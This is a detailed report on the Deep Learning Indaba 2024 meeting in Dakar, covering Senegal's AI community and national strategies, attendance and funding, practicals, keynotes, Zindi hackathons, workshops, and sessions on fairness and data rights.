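# The Deep Learning Indaba 2024 in Dakar and Senegal's place in African machine learning

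## How the Indaba came to Senegal, 2017 to August 2024

The Deep Learning Indaba is the yearly meeting of Africa's machine learning community, and it brings together students, academics, engineers and company founders. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. A charity of the same name runs the meeting, and "indaba" is a Zulu word for a gathering to discuss a matter. The 2024 meeting took place from 1 to 7 September at Amadou Mahtar Mbow University (UAM) in Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar, Senegal, and 617 people attended. Its theme was "Xam Xamlé", Wolof for gaining and sharing knowledge.

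The organisers said they chose Senegal mainly because it had a lively community of practitioners, which had formed since 2018, and a government with a new national AI strategy. The community supplied one of the meeting's three general chairs and the head of the local committee. The government, however, had put little of its strategy into practice by September 2024.

### A meeting, a charity and a network

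A group of researchers founded the Indaba in 2017. One of them, the South African computer scientist Vukosi Marivate, looked back on its first three years in *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona* (University of Pretoria, 2019). He wrote that Africa had until then lacked a strong, connected community in machine learning and data science, and had only small regional and national ones. The founders wanted Africans to contribute to the coming advances in AI, and also to own and shape them. *Yɛbɛtumi ("We Can")*, the Deep Learning Indaba's announcement of its 2023 meeting, contrasts this aim with being "observers and receivers". Research money was short, graduate programmes were few and data protection laws were often missing, but Marivate argued that practitioners could organise without waiting for any of these, and then press their governments.

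The Indaba is legally a British charity, Deep Learning Indaba Limited, registered in England and Wales. It is a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that many British non-profits use. Shakir Mohamed, a co-founder, chairs its trustees. Volunteers do the work, and there were more than 60 of them in 2024. In its annual report for 2023, the Deep Learning Indaba (2024) described three main programmes: the yearly meeting, a set of awards, and smaller national meetings called IndabaX.

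The IndabaX programme began a few months after the first Indaba. The organisation uses it to reach people who will never get a place at the main event. A team in one country sends a short proposal for a meeting, covering its content, outreach and budget. If the Indaba accepts the proposal, the team receives a grant of at most $2,000 and finds the venue, the speakers and the rest of the money itself. There were 13 IndabaX meetings in 2018. By October 2019 the network covered 27 countries, and for 2024 the Indaba selected 47.

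That last figure is the number of countries selected, and not all of them held meetings. The Deep Learning Indaba's impact report, *Xam Xamle* (2025), says that three of the 47 meetings did not take place, but its list of countries shows six that did not happen as planned, in Angola, the Central African Republic, Egypt, Mauritius, Sierra Leone and Sudan. Angola's team postponed for lack of money. Many of the other meetings drew between 100 and 300 people, by the organisers' estimates, so a grant of $2,000 came to between about $7 and $20 a head. The Indaba called its inability to pay more the programme's key challenge.

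### From Johannesburg to Dakar

The first Indaba, at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, had 330 delegates from 22 African countries. The second, at Stellenbosch in 2018, had 650. The meeting moved to Nairobi in 2019. The organisers planned to hold the 2020 meeting in Tunisia, but the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to cancel, and the Indaba did not meet again until 2022, in Tunis. Accra followed in 2023. According to the Deep Learning Indaba's *Yebetumi* (2024), the organisers had then reached their goal of taking the gathering to every part of the continent. Dakar was the second West African host in a row, and the first in a French-speaking country south of the Sahara.

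Sources disagree on whether the Dakar meeting was the sixth or seventh Indaba. The Deep Learning Indaba called it the sixth in its French press release of July (2024) and its English release of August (2024). Google, a sponsor, called it the "7th annual" meeting in Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2024*, and called the Kigali meeting a year later the eighth in Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2025*. Google gave no reason for its count. It probably includes the cancelled 2020 meeting, since counting every year from 2017 would make 2024 the eighth. The organisers' count matches the meetings held, which the Deep Learning Indaba's *IndabaX* page lists as 2017, 2018, 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

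### GalsenAI and its neighbours

The best-known Senegalese group at the time was GalsenAI, named after a slang word for Senegal that reverses its syllables. The group was founded in 2018. *Bataxal from an AI Enthusiast* (2024), an open letter by Daouda Tandiang Djiba, a data scientist in banking and the Deep Learning Indaba's general chair, lists his co-founders as Thierno Diop, Elias Waly Ba, Jean Michel Ahmad Sarr, Ousseynou Mbaye, Awa Ly, Leyla Salim and Derguene Mbaye. Derguene Mbaye, now GalsenAI's general manager, said they started it because AI was becoming a matter of world politics and hardly anyone in Senegal was talking about it. He was interviewed for *Le Sénégal trace sa voie vers un futur numérique avec l'IA* (2025), an issue of Socialnetlink's Senegalese technology magazine.

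GalsenAI's first large event was the first IndabaX Senegal, in 2019. Its academic partner was the public distance-learning university that is now the Université numérique Cheikh Hamidou Kane. Djiba went from there to the main Indaba in Nairobi, where he found a richer mix of African nationalities than he had ever seen in one place. Five years later he was helping to run the main Indaba. The IndabaX programme is meant to help people move, as he did, from a small national event to the continental one and then into the organisation, although his career alone is not evidence of how often this happens.

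In the years between, GalsenAI held talks, practical workshops, reading groups and hackathons, and gave certified courses to hundreds of people with instructors accredited by the chip maker Nvidia. It also set up a research arm. On its own page, 

GalsenAI describes the lab's work as collecting data, building models and publishing papers, mainly in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that handles human language. Its members expect AI to take off in Africa through African languages. They have worked with no steady income, little computing power and a language barrier. Mbaye told Socialnetlink that English-speaking guests drew far smaller audiences than French-speaking ones. This was awkward for a group about to welcome a continental meeting with many speakers from English-speaking institutions.

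Other groups had formed alongside it. The Dakar chapter of Women in Machine Learning and Data Science (WiMLDS) works to bring more women into the field and often shares events with GalsenAI. Ndiaye Dia, who studied mathematics and computing in Dakar and then AI at the École polytechnique in France, founded the Institut des Algorithmes du Sénégal (IAS) in December 2020 for research, development and training. A year later he added a science and technology fair for school pupils, students and professionals.

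AI Hub Senegal is an umbrella organisation for these three and the Senegalese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Djiba, its co-founder and president, told Socialnetlink it was created because too many initiatives were doing much the same thing for the same people, while researchers, start-ups and established companies stayed apart. The Indaba's organisers already counted the hub as a partner in August 2024, but an event listing on Accrue's *Lancement* page dated its official launch to 26 August 2025.

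The state had also begun to take an interest. In March 2024 Sénégal Numérique, the agency that runs the government's digital infrastructure, signed a three-year partnership with GalsenAI (Njoya, 2024, *Sénégal Numérique SA and Galsen AI Join Forces to Drive AI Innovation*). The agency was to host the group's AI platforms, and the partners considered a tool to gauge opinion of public services from social media posts.

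### The data strategy and the AI strategy

The government's plan for data came before its plan for AI. In March 2023 the digital ministry, then under Moussa Bocar Thiam, held a two-day drafting workshop with Smart Africa, an alliance of African states for digital policy, and the German development agency GIZ, according to ITWeb's *Senegal teams up with Smart Africa to draw digital roadmap* (2023). The summary of the *Stratégie Nationale des Données du Sénégal* sets out 59 measures up to 2028, on regulation, infrastructure, skills and uses of data. It acknowledges that Senegal had no rules on AI. One measure assigned the ministry to write a national AI strategy, and another called for opening the country's supercomputer to start-ups and companies.

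Work on the AI strategy was under way by July 2023, when the ministry held a first awareness workshop in Dakar with GIZ and Expertise France, the French agency for technical cooperation. The aim was to agree on a roadmap, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Workshop AI Capacity Building* (2023). Expertise France played a large part in the drafting, and members of GalsenAI also contributed.

The ministry published the resulting strategy in 2023. The OECD's *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, summarises four objectives, supported by 52 actions: to use AI for the government's development plan, to improve living conditions, to lead and support the West African region, and to keep AI trustworthy. The ministry committed to training about 90,000 people in data science and AI by 2028, from students to decision-makers, and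 to forming a national AI cluster by the end of 2025. It also planned a research and training institute, public money for research and start-ups, a shared store of public and private data, and a national ethics committee. It envisaged impact assessments for high-risk systems. It described the Senegalese scene as "dynamic but fragmented", which is close to Djiba's reason for starting AI Hub Senegal.

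The date of the AI strategy's validation is less certain. The OECD gives 2023 as the year of publication, but its list of *AI initiatives from Senegal* gives 2024 as the starting year. In March 2024 Brookings (2024) counted Senegal among seven African countries that had drafted AI strategies, and found no African country with formal AI regulation. Djiba's Deep Learning Indaba letter of 26 June 2024 describes both the data strategy and the AI strategy as already validated. So the AI strategy was drafted mainly in 2023 and validated by June 2024.

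The organisers stated in the Deep Learning Indaba's impact report that implementation of the national AI strategy had begun by the time of the meeting. This was true in a narrow sense, but the validated strategy had not yet changed much. In May 2024, four months before the Indaba, the French embassy and the ministry launched Sen Hub IA, a programme that used foreign money to pay for the first activities on the strategy's roadmap. Its first summer school for university teachers took place only in April 2025. In the Paris Peace Forum's *Stratégie Nationale IA du Sénégal* (2025), Expertise France still described its task as the "development and operationalization" of the strategy. The strategy also served the development plan of the previous president, whom Bassirou Diomaye Faye had succeeded in April 2024.

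### Organisers, campus and theme

Three general chairs led the 2024 meeting: Emily Muller, Elizabeth Benson and Djiba. Volunteer committees with members from many countries handled the programme, sponsorship, applications, travel, and accessibility and safety. Derguene Mbaye, who chaired the eight-member local committee, had trained in telecommunications before turning to NLP for African languages, and he held a Google PhD fellowship. His colleagues included Sokhar Samb, who teaches AI at the Dakar American University of Science and Technology and founded an association that encourages girls to take up science, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Senegal's Sokhar Samb Inspires Children and Youth Through AI and Robotics Education*.

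UAM hosted the Indaba and was its official academic partner. In his letter, Djiba thanked the rector, Ibrahima Cissé, the vice-rector, Roger Marcelin Faye, and the head of campus student services for their support. In the Indaba's press release, Cissé presented the meeting as part of the university's commitment to research, innovation and service "for all Africans".

In the same release, the general chairs attributed the choice of Senegal to its IndabaX and GalsenAI communities, its partnerships with AI Hub Senegal and its commitment to a national AI strategy. The impact report also cites the country's standing in digital services among pan-African bodies. Djiba wrote that Senegal was ready to become a leading hub for West and Francophone Africa. This praise came from the hosts themselves. Djiba had co-founded GalsenAI, presided over AI Hub Senegal and sat on the IndabaX committee, so three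 of the strengths the chairs listed were partly his own work. The praise may still be accurate, since the groups had been active for years, but the overlap suggests a small circle in which a few people helped run several organisations at once.

According to the Deep Learning Indaba's page for the 2024 meeting, the theme was inspired by the lives and work of two Senegalese writers, the novelist Mariama Bâ and the historian Cheikh Anta Diop. Djiba translated "Xam Xamlé" more forcefully, as "arm yourself with knowledge and share it", echoing Diop's call to young people to arm themselves with knowledge "to the teeth". The trustees opened their impact report with a passage from Bâ's novel *So Long a Letter* about an army without drums or uniforms that plants the flag of knowledge. They applied the passage to the Indaba's volunteers.

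### Money and sponsors

The Indaba met its target of raising more than $700,000 for its activities in 2024. The yearly meeting was the largest expense. By comparison, full grants to all 47 IndabaX countries would have cost $94,000. That year the charity also distributed about $500,000 from the Lacuna Fund to projects on African language technology.

The Indaba names its sponsorship tiers after African geography. Its 2024 page lists Mawenzi (a peak of Kilimanjaro), then Congo and Zambezi. Google Research called itself a "Nile Sponsor", but that page has no Nile tier. Askya Investment Partners, the German research centre CISPA, the French mining company Eramet and the Tony Blair Institute paid for activities for women in machine learning, the first time the Indaba had money reserved for this purpose.

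Google, CISPA, Eramet and the Tony Blair Institute all have their headquarters in Europe or the United States, so a movement for African ownership of AI still relied in part on foreign institutions to pay for its main event. The trustees' stated worry, however, was that the cost of the meeting was rising while donors' habits were changing. They had begun to look for a wider range of donors who would commit for several years at a time.

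## The week in Dakar: participants, talks and technical work

The 617 people at the Dakar meeting spent three days on coding sessions and talks, two on research presentations and two on workshops. Much of the work they discussed was meant for places with little data, little computing power or an unreliable internet connection. The organisers counted applicants, grants, papers and posters, but they had not yet measured what participants learned or how they used it afterwards.

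### Who came

The Deep Learning Indaba had 617 attendees, slightly fewer than the meeting at Stellenbosch six years earlier. There were 2,775 applicants, which gives a rough acceptance rate of 22%, but the organisers did not publish how many offers they made. The true rate may have been higher, because some accepted applicants probably could not travel, or lower, because the 617 probably include speakers, organisers and sponsors' staff who never competed for a place.

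Women made up 40% of attendees, or about 247 people; the organisers' target is parity. Participants represented 67 countries, 37 of them African, so at least ten of the 47 countries that held an IndabaX that year had nobody at the main event.

The Indaba awarded 317 accommodation grants and 200 full travel scholarships, equal to 51% and 32% of attendance. One person could presumably receive both, so between 317 and 517 people had help with their costs. If all of them came, they made up between 51% and 84% of attendees.

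### Three days of practicals

From Sunday to Tuesday, attendees chose one two-hour practical a day from a total of 11 (Deep Learning Indaba, 2024). Sunday's practicals covered foundations: an introduction to machine learning, probability, and graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, such as links between people or atoms. Monday's choices were large language models, image generation, responsible AI, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Tuesday's were more applied and included AI for biology, recommender systems, adapting language models on limited hardware, and federated learning, which trains a shared model across several devices or institutions while each keeps its own data.

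The organisers expected trouble with the internet in Senegal, so they designed the notebooks to run offline on an ordinary laptop processor and marked the parts that needed graphics chips for people to try online later. Attendees had to install the software before they travelled. Designing the notebooks this way also made them easier to reuse in universities with similar limits. One participant told the organisers, "I might use some parts of the federated learning practical in my class".

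Staff from InstaDeep, an AI company with offices in cities including London, Tunis, Lagos and Cape Town, taught the reinforcement learning practical. According to InstaDeep's *Sharing knowledge and accelerating innovation at Deep Learning Indaba 2024* (2024), participants built a simulated version of the number puzzle 2048. Such a simulation, called an environment, defines which moves the program can make, what each one leads to and how much reward it earns.

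### The limits of models, and a case for agents

The Deep Learning Indaba's *Keynote Speakers* page listed Samy Bengio of Apple, Caglar Gulcehre of the Swiss university EPFL, the radiologist Judy Gichoya of Emory University, and Isabel Valera of Saarland University. All four spoke, Valera on causality and ethics. Pekarek Rosin (2024), in *Workshop at the Deep Learning Indaba, Senegal*, named Bengio's and Valera's keynotes among the highlights of the week. Lukman Aliyu Jibril, who tutored at two of the practicals and kept a daily blog, heard Gulcehre on Wednesday and Gichoya on Thursday. The provisional timetable had no keynote on Wednesday, so the organisers seem to have moved Gulcehre's.

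In the Indaba's August press release, Bengio said he would discuss reasoning problems "which will remain hard, despite current scaling approaches and hype". Scaling means making models larger and training them on more data. Oladipupo (2024) reports in *A JOURNEY OF MANY FIRSTS* that Bengio gave his talk, "Learning to Reason is Hard", on Tuesday and focused on how much harder reasoning is for AI than for people.

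Her account does not include his reasons, but Bengio had given a talk with the same title in Montreal that June. In the abstract, on UQAM's *Learning to reason is hard* (2024) page, he defined reasoning as drawing conclusions efficiently by composing concepts already learned. This is difficult because a model must handle combinations missing from its training data. One version of this problem is length generalisation: a model that has learned to solve short problems may fail on longer ones that follow the same rules. He wrote that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can achieve length generalisation on some problems but not others. He probably made a similar case in Dakar.

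His forecast was about the methods of 2024 and is not a guide to what models can do now. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *Reasoning with LLMs*, Bengio still reported negative results on mathematics problems and logic puzzles, but followed them with ways to improve models' reasoning.

Jibril noted that Gulcehre's lecture covered both what LLMs could do and where they fell short, but did not record which limits Gulcehre discussed.

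Gichoya's talk was titled "Shortcuts Causing Bias in Medical Imaging". A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that correlates with a diagnosis in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. For example, it might learn to recognise the scanner used at a hospital with many severe cases. It would then do well on tests from that hospital and badly elsewhere. Jibril reported that Gichoya traced such biases partly to limited datasets and partly to discriminative learning itself. This method trains a model only to tell categories apart, so the model can use any feature that separates them. If she is right, collecting more African scans would help but would not be enough, and hospitals would also need to check what a model relies on.

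Karim Beguir, InstaDeep's co-founder, was more optimistic in his Monday talk, which was separate from the keynotes. Jibril (2024), in *Day 2 at Deep Learning Indaba 2024*, summed up his central message as "agents are the future", meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Beguir argued that Africans had an unusual opportunity because anyone could now download and adapt strong models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. He also described Project Tatooine, a plan with the training company GoMyCode to develop AI talent in less developed places. Beguir had a commercial interest in his forecast, since InstaDeep sells decision-making systems to businesses. Users of free models also still have to pay for the computers needed to run them, a problem that came up again in Friday's language workshop.

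### The hackathons

During the week, InstaDeep and Meta each set a programming contest on the African data science platform Zindi. The Indaba's organisers reported 220 participants from 30 countries and $10,000 in prizes.

The figure of 220 is the total number of sign-ups for two contests, and only 101 of those sign-ups were active. InstaDeep's contest had 101 sign-ups, 43 of them active, according to Zindi's *Snakes and Sequences* (2024) page. Meta's had 119, with 58 active, according to Zindi's *Tuning Meta LLMs for African Language Machine Translation* (2024). The total counts some people twice, including Jibril, who joined both contests. The number of countries is also uncertain, since InstaDeep counted 31 for its own contest alone.

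#### Reading snake venom

Snakebite is a neglected tropical disease that is most common in poor rural areas, as EMBL's *decoding the secrets of snake venom* explains. In its brief for the contest, Zindi called venomous snakes a major public health challenge in Senegal. Venoms there are potent and vary widely, and traditionally made antivenoms are often inadequate. To design better ones, researchers need to know what each venom contains.

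A common method is tandem mass spectrometry, in which a machine breaks peptides, short chains of amino acids, into charged fragments and measures them. The resulting spectrum is a set of peaks showing the fragments' mass-to-charge ratios and abundance. Researchers usually identify a peptide by matching its spectrum against a database of known proteins, but this often fails with venoms because many of their components are not in any database. In *de novo* sequencing, a program works out the order of the amino acids from the spectrum alone. InstaDeep had built a model, InstaNovo, for this.

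Entrants had to improve InstaNovo's results without training a new model of that size. According to the task brief, which joe052 reproduced in the code repository *snakes*, InstaDeep supplied the model's inputs and its top five predicted sequences for each spectrum, with a confidence value for each prediction. It also supplied extra measurements such as retention time, the time a peptide takes to pass through a separating column before it is measured. The spectra were noisy, and the confidence values were often a poor guide to whether a prediction was correct. Entrants had to correct these values and remove false matches.

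Each line of an entry had an identifier, a predicted sequence and a confidence. Zindi's example gives the sequence VSEELED a confidence of 0.4 and THLMSESE a confidence of 0.8. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as predictions are accepted one at a time, from highest confidence to lowest. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct answers that have been found so far. The area is larger when correct predictions rank above wrong ones. If VSEELED were right and THLMSESE wrong, swapping their confidences would raise the score without changing either sequence.

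Entrants could see their scores on about 30% of the test data during the week. Zindi based the final ranking on the other 70%, so nobody could win by tuning an entry to the visible scores.

The winners were Alexander Ifenaike, Sodiq Babawale and Busayo Awobade of Team Kasa. In Zindi's *First Place Solution* (2024), the team explained that the starter code submitted InstaNovo's first guess with its original confidence. They applied the starter code's filters to the test data, adjusted the cut-off points, then blanked out the rejected predictions and gave them the lowest possible confidence. They also added a filter based on retention time. The largest gain came at the end, when they trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, to adjust the remaining confidences. It used simple features such as the average and spread of the peaks.

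They had also tried to correct the sequences themselves with a second large model, InstaNovo+, but it took some time to train and did not help much. The winning entry relied on methods that needed little computation and on a careful reading of the problem. The team also credited a session on venom by Nicolas Lopez, InstaDeep's office hours and the InstaNovo paper. The contest improved one early step in the study of venom. Making an antivenom from such results would still require confirming the sequences and doing the laboratory and clinical work.

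#### Translating into Twi

Entrants in Meta's contest had to build a program to translate English into Twi, a language of Ghana. Zindi encouraged them to adapt one of Meta's open models. The group GhanaNLP supplied 4,800 sentence pairs for training and 3,200 sentences for testing, which is very little data for machine translation. One entrant therefore chose NLLB, a Meta model already trained to translate between 200 languages, including Twi, according to *Tuning Meta LLMs for African Language Machine Translation*. Zindi labelled both contests "Helping Senegal", but this one did not involve a Senegalese language.

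### Papers and posters

Wednesday and Thursday were for research. The organisers sent 48 papers for review, down from 80 in 2023, and each paper received two reviews. The organisers attributed the drop to a new publication route. They said that quality had risen, with stronger methods and more thorough experiments, but gave no scores to support this. The papers covered health, especially the monitoring of infectious diseases, as well as NLP, climate, maps and satellite data, and core machine learning.

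The new route to publication was a special volume of proceedings from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, for work related to the United Nations development goals. Students whose papers were chosen for a symposium on Friday had ten minutes to present and five for questions, according to the programme from IJCAI (2024). They could then revise their papers for the volume, with guidance from the organisers. Such help matters to researchers whose universities have few people experienced in international publishing.

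The Indaba also received 248 poster submissions, mainly on health care, African languages, farming and the environment, and core machine learning. The organisers singled out one on using radio recordings to study what Ugandans thought about an Ebola outbreak, and another on a translation system for Tangale, a Nigerian language. Oladipupo presented a system that finds place names in news reports of electoral violence and puts them on a map. She had tested it on Nigeria's 2023 elections. The map could help officials or observers decide where to send people, but it would miss violence in places journalists do not reach.

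Thursday also had a session for start-ups and an "ideathon" on health, where teams proposed projects to a jury. The Indaba ran its own, broader Ideathon over the following three months. It drew 29 applications, up from 22 the year before, and the organisers paired 21 teams with mentors.

### Friday's workshops

Eight workshops ran at the same time on Friday, which Jibril (2024) noted with some regret in *Deep Learning Indaba 2024 Day 6*. They included the four described below, the publishing symposium, one on computer vision with few labelled images, and a first workshop on AI and neuroscience. *The NeuroAI Workshop at the 2024 Deep Learning Indaba* (2024), written by the workshop's organisers, states that Africa accounts for very little of the world's research in computational neuroscience. Saturday's shorter workshops dealt mainly with AI safety and regulation, mapping, and computing infrastructure.

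#### African languages

Masakhane, a pan-African research community for African languages, organised the NLP workshop, "Voices of Africa", with Data Science Nigeria, the Gates Foundation, the non-profit CLEAR Global and a programme of the German agency GIZ. According to Masakhane's *Voices of Africa* (2024) page, the workshop aimed to take stock of the field and find the most promising ways to build shared data and models. The schedule gave almost an hour each to making datasets and to deciding who should govern them.

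Oladipupo chaired a panel on languages that LLMs serve badly. She reported that its main conclusion was to build smaller, more efficient models specialised for African uses. One of the panellists was Jade Abbott of the South African company Lelapa AI, which had such a model on the way. Abbott's presentation of it impressed a doctoral student at the University of Pretoria, according to DSFSI (2024), the blog of a research group there. Smaller models need less computing power, which is a strong argument for them where it is scarce, but they still need training data in the language. The Twi contest had only 4,800 sentence pairs, and the entrant who chose NLLB relied on a model that Meta had already trained on far more text. Following the panel's advice therefore requires either the slower work of collecting data or adapting large models that others have built.

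#### Climate

AfriClimate AI, a volunteer research community, began at the previous Indaba, in Accra. Rendani Mbuvha included a slide about the shortage of climate data in his talk there and found that almost everyone in the room had the same problem. A year later the group ran a full-day workshop, which its members described in AIhub's *AfriClimate AI participation at the Deep Learning Indaba 2024* (2024).

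Jason Hickey, the head of Google Research's office in Accra, told the audience that they could now run a global weather forecast model on a laptop. Conventional global forecasts need a supercomputer. A tutorial by Sabrina Amrouche addressed whether such forecasts are right for a particular area. It compared models with reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model, and with direct measurements from TAHMO, a network of African weather stations. Without station measurements, a model can look accurate mainly because it agrees with the model used in the reanalysis.

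Bibiane Danille Tsemo won the prize for best short talk, which presented a flood forecasting model. She used weather and river data from the Ouémé basin at Bonou, in Benin. Her model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads measurements in order and retains information from earlier ones. This suits flood forecasting because a flood depends on the rain of previous days as well as today's. She chose the model's settings by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. AfriClimate AI called the forecasts accurate and suitable for use in real time, but gave no error rates or comparison with existing flood warnings.

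#### Health

Two volunteer communities, Sisonke Biotik and Ro'ya, organised the health workshop. Mercy Asiedu of Google planned to argue that bias in medical AI starts well before anyone trains a model. According to her abstract on Ro'ya's *DS4Health Africa DLI Workshop, Dakar, Senegal* (2024) page, companies design medical devices without poorer countries in mind, so clinics there have fewer of them. Those clinics then produce less data, and models trained without that data may work badly for their patients. Jibril, who attended, confirmed that Asiedu spoke and that she called for test datasets that reflect Africa's diverse population. Her account complements Gichoya's explanation of how a model can go wrong even with the data it has.

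Another Google researcher, MohamedElfatih MohamedKhair, presented SKAI, which uses satellite images to assess damage after disasters. The organisers had announced Python tutorials on medical images. Jibril reported a practical on health data in R, another programming language, and a session in which groups of strangers had to pitch a health care idea.

#### Robotics

Robots are expensive, and the organisers of the robotics workshop named access to hardware as a significant obstacle to research in Africa. Their solution in Dakar, described in *Robot Learning for Africa* (2024), was to have participants program robot arms over the internet, using machines that belonged to Scaleup Robotics, a Swedish company. This gives students practice with real robots at low cost, but it needs a good connection and leaves someone else in control of the equipment. Benjamin Rosman, a co-founder of the Indaba,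 spoke about reinforcement learning for robots, and Sekou Remy of Google spoke about moving from research to industry.

### What the organisers did not measure

The organisers believe that the Indaba helps people continue their studies or find work, but they admitted in the impact report that they know this only from individual stories and "are yet to systematically collect impact" on education. They planned to work on this over the next couple of years. One story is about Amathambo AI, a company that began as a team at an earlier Ideathon. South African doctors were trying out its software for planning hospital shifts. This is a good result, but such stories may overstate the Indaba's effect, because people who succeed are more likely to stay in touch and ambitious people might have done well without it.

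The organisers could start with the application forms, in which all 2,775 applicants had to explain how they would share what they learned when they returned home. They could ask attendees a year later whether they had done so, and compare the attendees' careers with those of similar applicants who did not get a place.

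## Responsible and safe AI at the Dakar meeting

Responsible AI came up on at least four of the seven days in Dakar, in a tutorial, a keynote, a practical and several workshops. Most of these sessions were about fairness, data rights and inclusion. AI safety research also covers misuse, such as AI-generated disinformation, and loss of human control, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people cannot easily stop it. Neither subject appears in any known session title. One workshop had "safe" in its title, but too little is on record to tell whether its speakers discussed either subject.

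The organisers listed responsible AI first among five key themes in their August press release. The Deep Learning Indaba's *Code of Ethics and Conduct* uses "safe" in a more everyday sense, requiring every participant to help make the meeting safe for people of any gender, race, religion or income.

### Trustworthy machine learning

Awa Dieng of Google was due to give a 90-minute tutorial called "Trustworthy ML" on Sunday morning, according to Google Research. The term usually covers qualities such as fairness (not disadvantaging people because of their group), interpretability (letting people understand a model's results) and robustness (continuing to work when conditions change). It is not clear which of these Dieng emphasised. Jibril went to a talk on fairness in machine learning that day, which may have been hers, but he did not name the speaker.

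### How a causal model can reveal unfairness

Monday's keynote was "Causethical ML: From Theory to Practice". Jibril did not name this speaker either, and the Deep Learning Indaba's online programme lists the keynotes without titles, but the speaker was almost certainly Isabel Valera. She was one of the four keynote speakers, and *Causethical ML*, an event page from the Spanish research institute DaSCI, announces a talk by her with the same title as the keynote.

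In the abstract there, Valera proposes using causal reasoning to study whether automated decisions are fair and why a system made them. A small invented example shows why correlation may not be enough. A foundation receives applications for study grants from 100 women and 100 men, and gives grants to 50 of each. Gender and success are uncorrelated, so a simple check finds nothing wrong. The picture changes when the applicants' academic records are taken into account:

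| | Strong record | Weaker record | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who got a grant | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Men who got a grant | 32 of 40 (80%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to get a grant, both among applicants with strong records and among the others. The gap wasn't visible in the totals because a larger share of the women had strong records. If the foundation had treated women as it treated men, 64 of the women with strong records and 6 of the others would have received grants, for a total of 70 instead of 50.

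A causal model, which sets out what influences what, helps to decide which way of splitting the table is right. In this model, gender and the academic record both affect the decision directly. The 20-point gap measures the direct effect of gender only if the record is a fair measure and no other relevant factor differs between the groups. If the foundation's assessors grade the records and mark women down, the table could look the same, but some women in the "weaker" column would belong in the "strong" one, and comparing applicants with the same grade would miss part of the discrimination.

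In the abstract, Valera stresses that such problems are hard to solve in practice and suggests causal generative models as a partial remedy. These neural networks learn from observed data but can estimate answers to two kinds of "what if" question. An interventional question is about a change of policy, such as how many women would get grants if assessors could not see applicants' gender. A counterfactual question is about one case, such as whether a particular woman would have got a grant if the foundation had treated her as a man. The answers depend on assumptions about causes, which observed data alone usually cannot confirm. Valera stressed the practical limits again a year later in the abstract of a Munich talk, posted on MCML's page *Practical Causal Reasoning as a Means for Ethical ML* (2025).

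Jibril took from the keynote that fair algorithms benefit everyone in the long run, but this is not always true. If the foundation can afford only 100 grants, each extra grant for a woman means one fewer for a man. The case for changing the rule is that the old one was unjust, and this holds even though some men would lose out.

### The Responsible AI practical

Later on Monday, Jibril helped teach the Responsible AI practical from notebooks in English and French. The French version appears to have been new. In the Deep Learning Indaba (2023) list of practicals for Accra, only two of the ten had a French notebook, and Responsible AI was not one of them. The Deep Learning Indaba keeps the 2024 notebooks in a public GitHub repository called "indaba-pracs-2024".

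The Dakar session probably followed a similar plan to the one in Accra. Participants there first suggested definitions of fairness for particular uses of AI. They then wrote code for definitions from the research literature and tried ways to make simple linear models fairer.

In an invented example of the calculations, a bank uses a model to assess 100 loan applicants from a city and 100 from rural areas. Sixty of the city applicants would repay, and the model approves 54 of them, plus 6 who would default. Forty of the rural applicants would repay, and the model approves 24 of them, plus 6 who would default.

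Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, requires equal approval rates. The model fails this test because it approves 60% of city applicants and 30% of rural ones. Equal opportunity, another definition, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval wherever they live. The model fails this test too, because it approves 90% of the people who would repay in the city (54 of 60) and 60% in rural areas (24 of 40).

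The bank could lower the score that rural applicants need. Suppose the model then approves 36 of the 40 who would repay and 9 who would default. Applicants who would repay now have a 90% chance of approval in both groups, so the model meets equal opportunity. It still fails demographic parity, because it approves 45% of rural applicants and 60% of the other group. To close that gap, the bank would have to approve 15 more rural applicants, of whom at most 4 would repay and at least 11 would end up with debts they could not pay.

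Choosing a definition is therefore partly a moral decision that code cannot settle. It may depend on why fewer rural applicants would repay, which brings back Valera's question about causes. The example also leaves out that real banks never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

### Data rights, regulation and "safer spaces"

The full-day workshop "Empowering African Voices in AI" took place on Friday. Its organisers included Chris Emezue of Lanfrica Labs, legal scholars from Pretoria and Nairobi, and Sarah Luger of MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems. The agenda included a 90-minute tutorial on licences by Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, according to the page *Empowering African Voices in AI* (2024) from CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

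A licence sets out what other people may do with a dataset or a model. A group that records people speaking an African language could choose an open licence, which lets anyone use the recordings, including a large company building a product to sell. A licence that forbids commercial use would prevent this, but it would also stop a small African start-up from building a product with the recordings. Okorie and Omino planned to help participants choose a licence to suit each project and its cultural setting.

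A suitable licence is not enough if the speakers never agreed to that use of their voices. The agenda included a one-hour panel on data rights with Chinasa Okolo, Leonida Mutuku and Vukosi Marivate, and the workshop's aims included ethical data collection, but no session had consent in its title. The organisers used the word "safety" only about data, as one of several challenges in cross-cultural work.

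The agenda also had two slots for Meta, totalling an hour: a keynote and a talk on data for low-resource languages. Another version of the agenda, on Emezue's *Empowering African Voices in AI* page, lists the keynote as "AI by Africa, for Africa" and does not mention Meta. Meta may have given a talk under that title, or the organisers may have changed the speaker.

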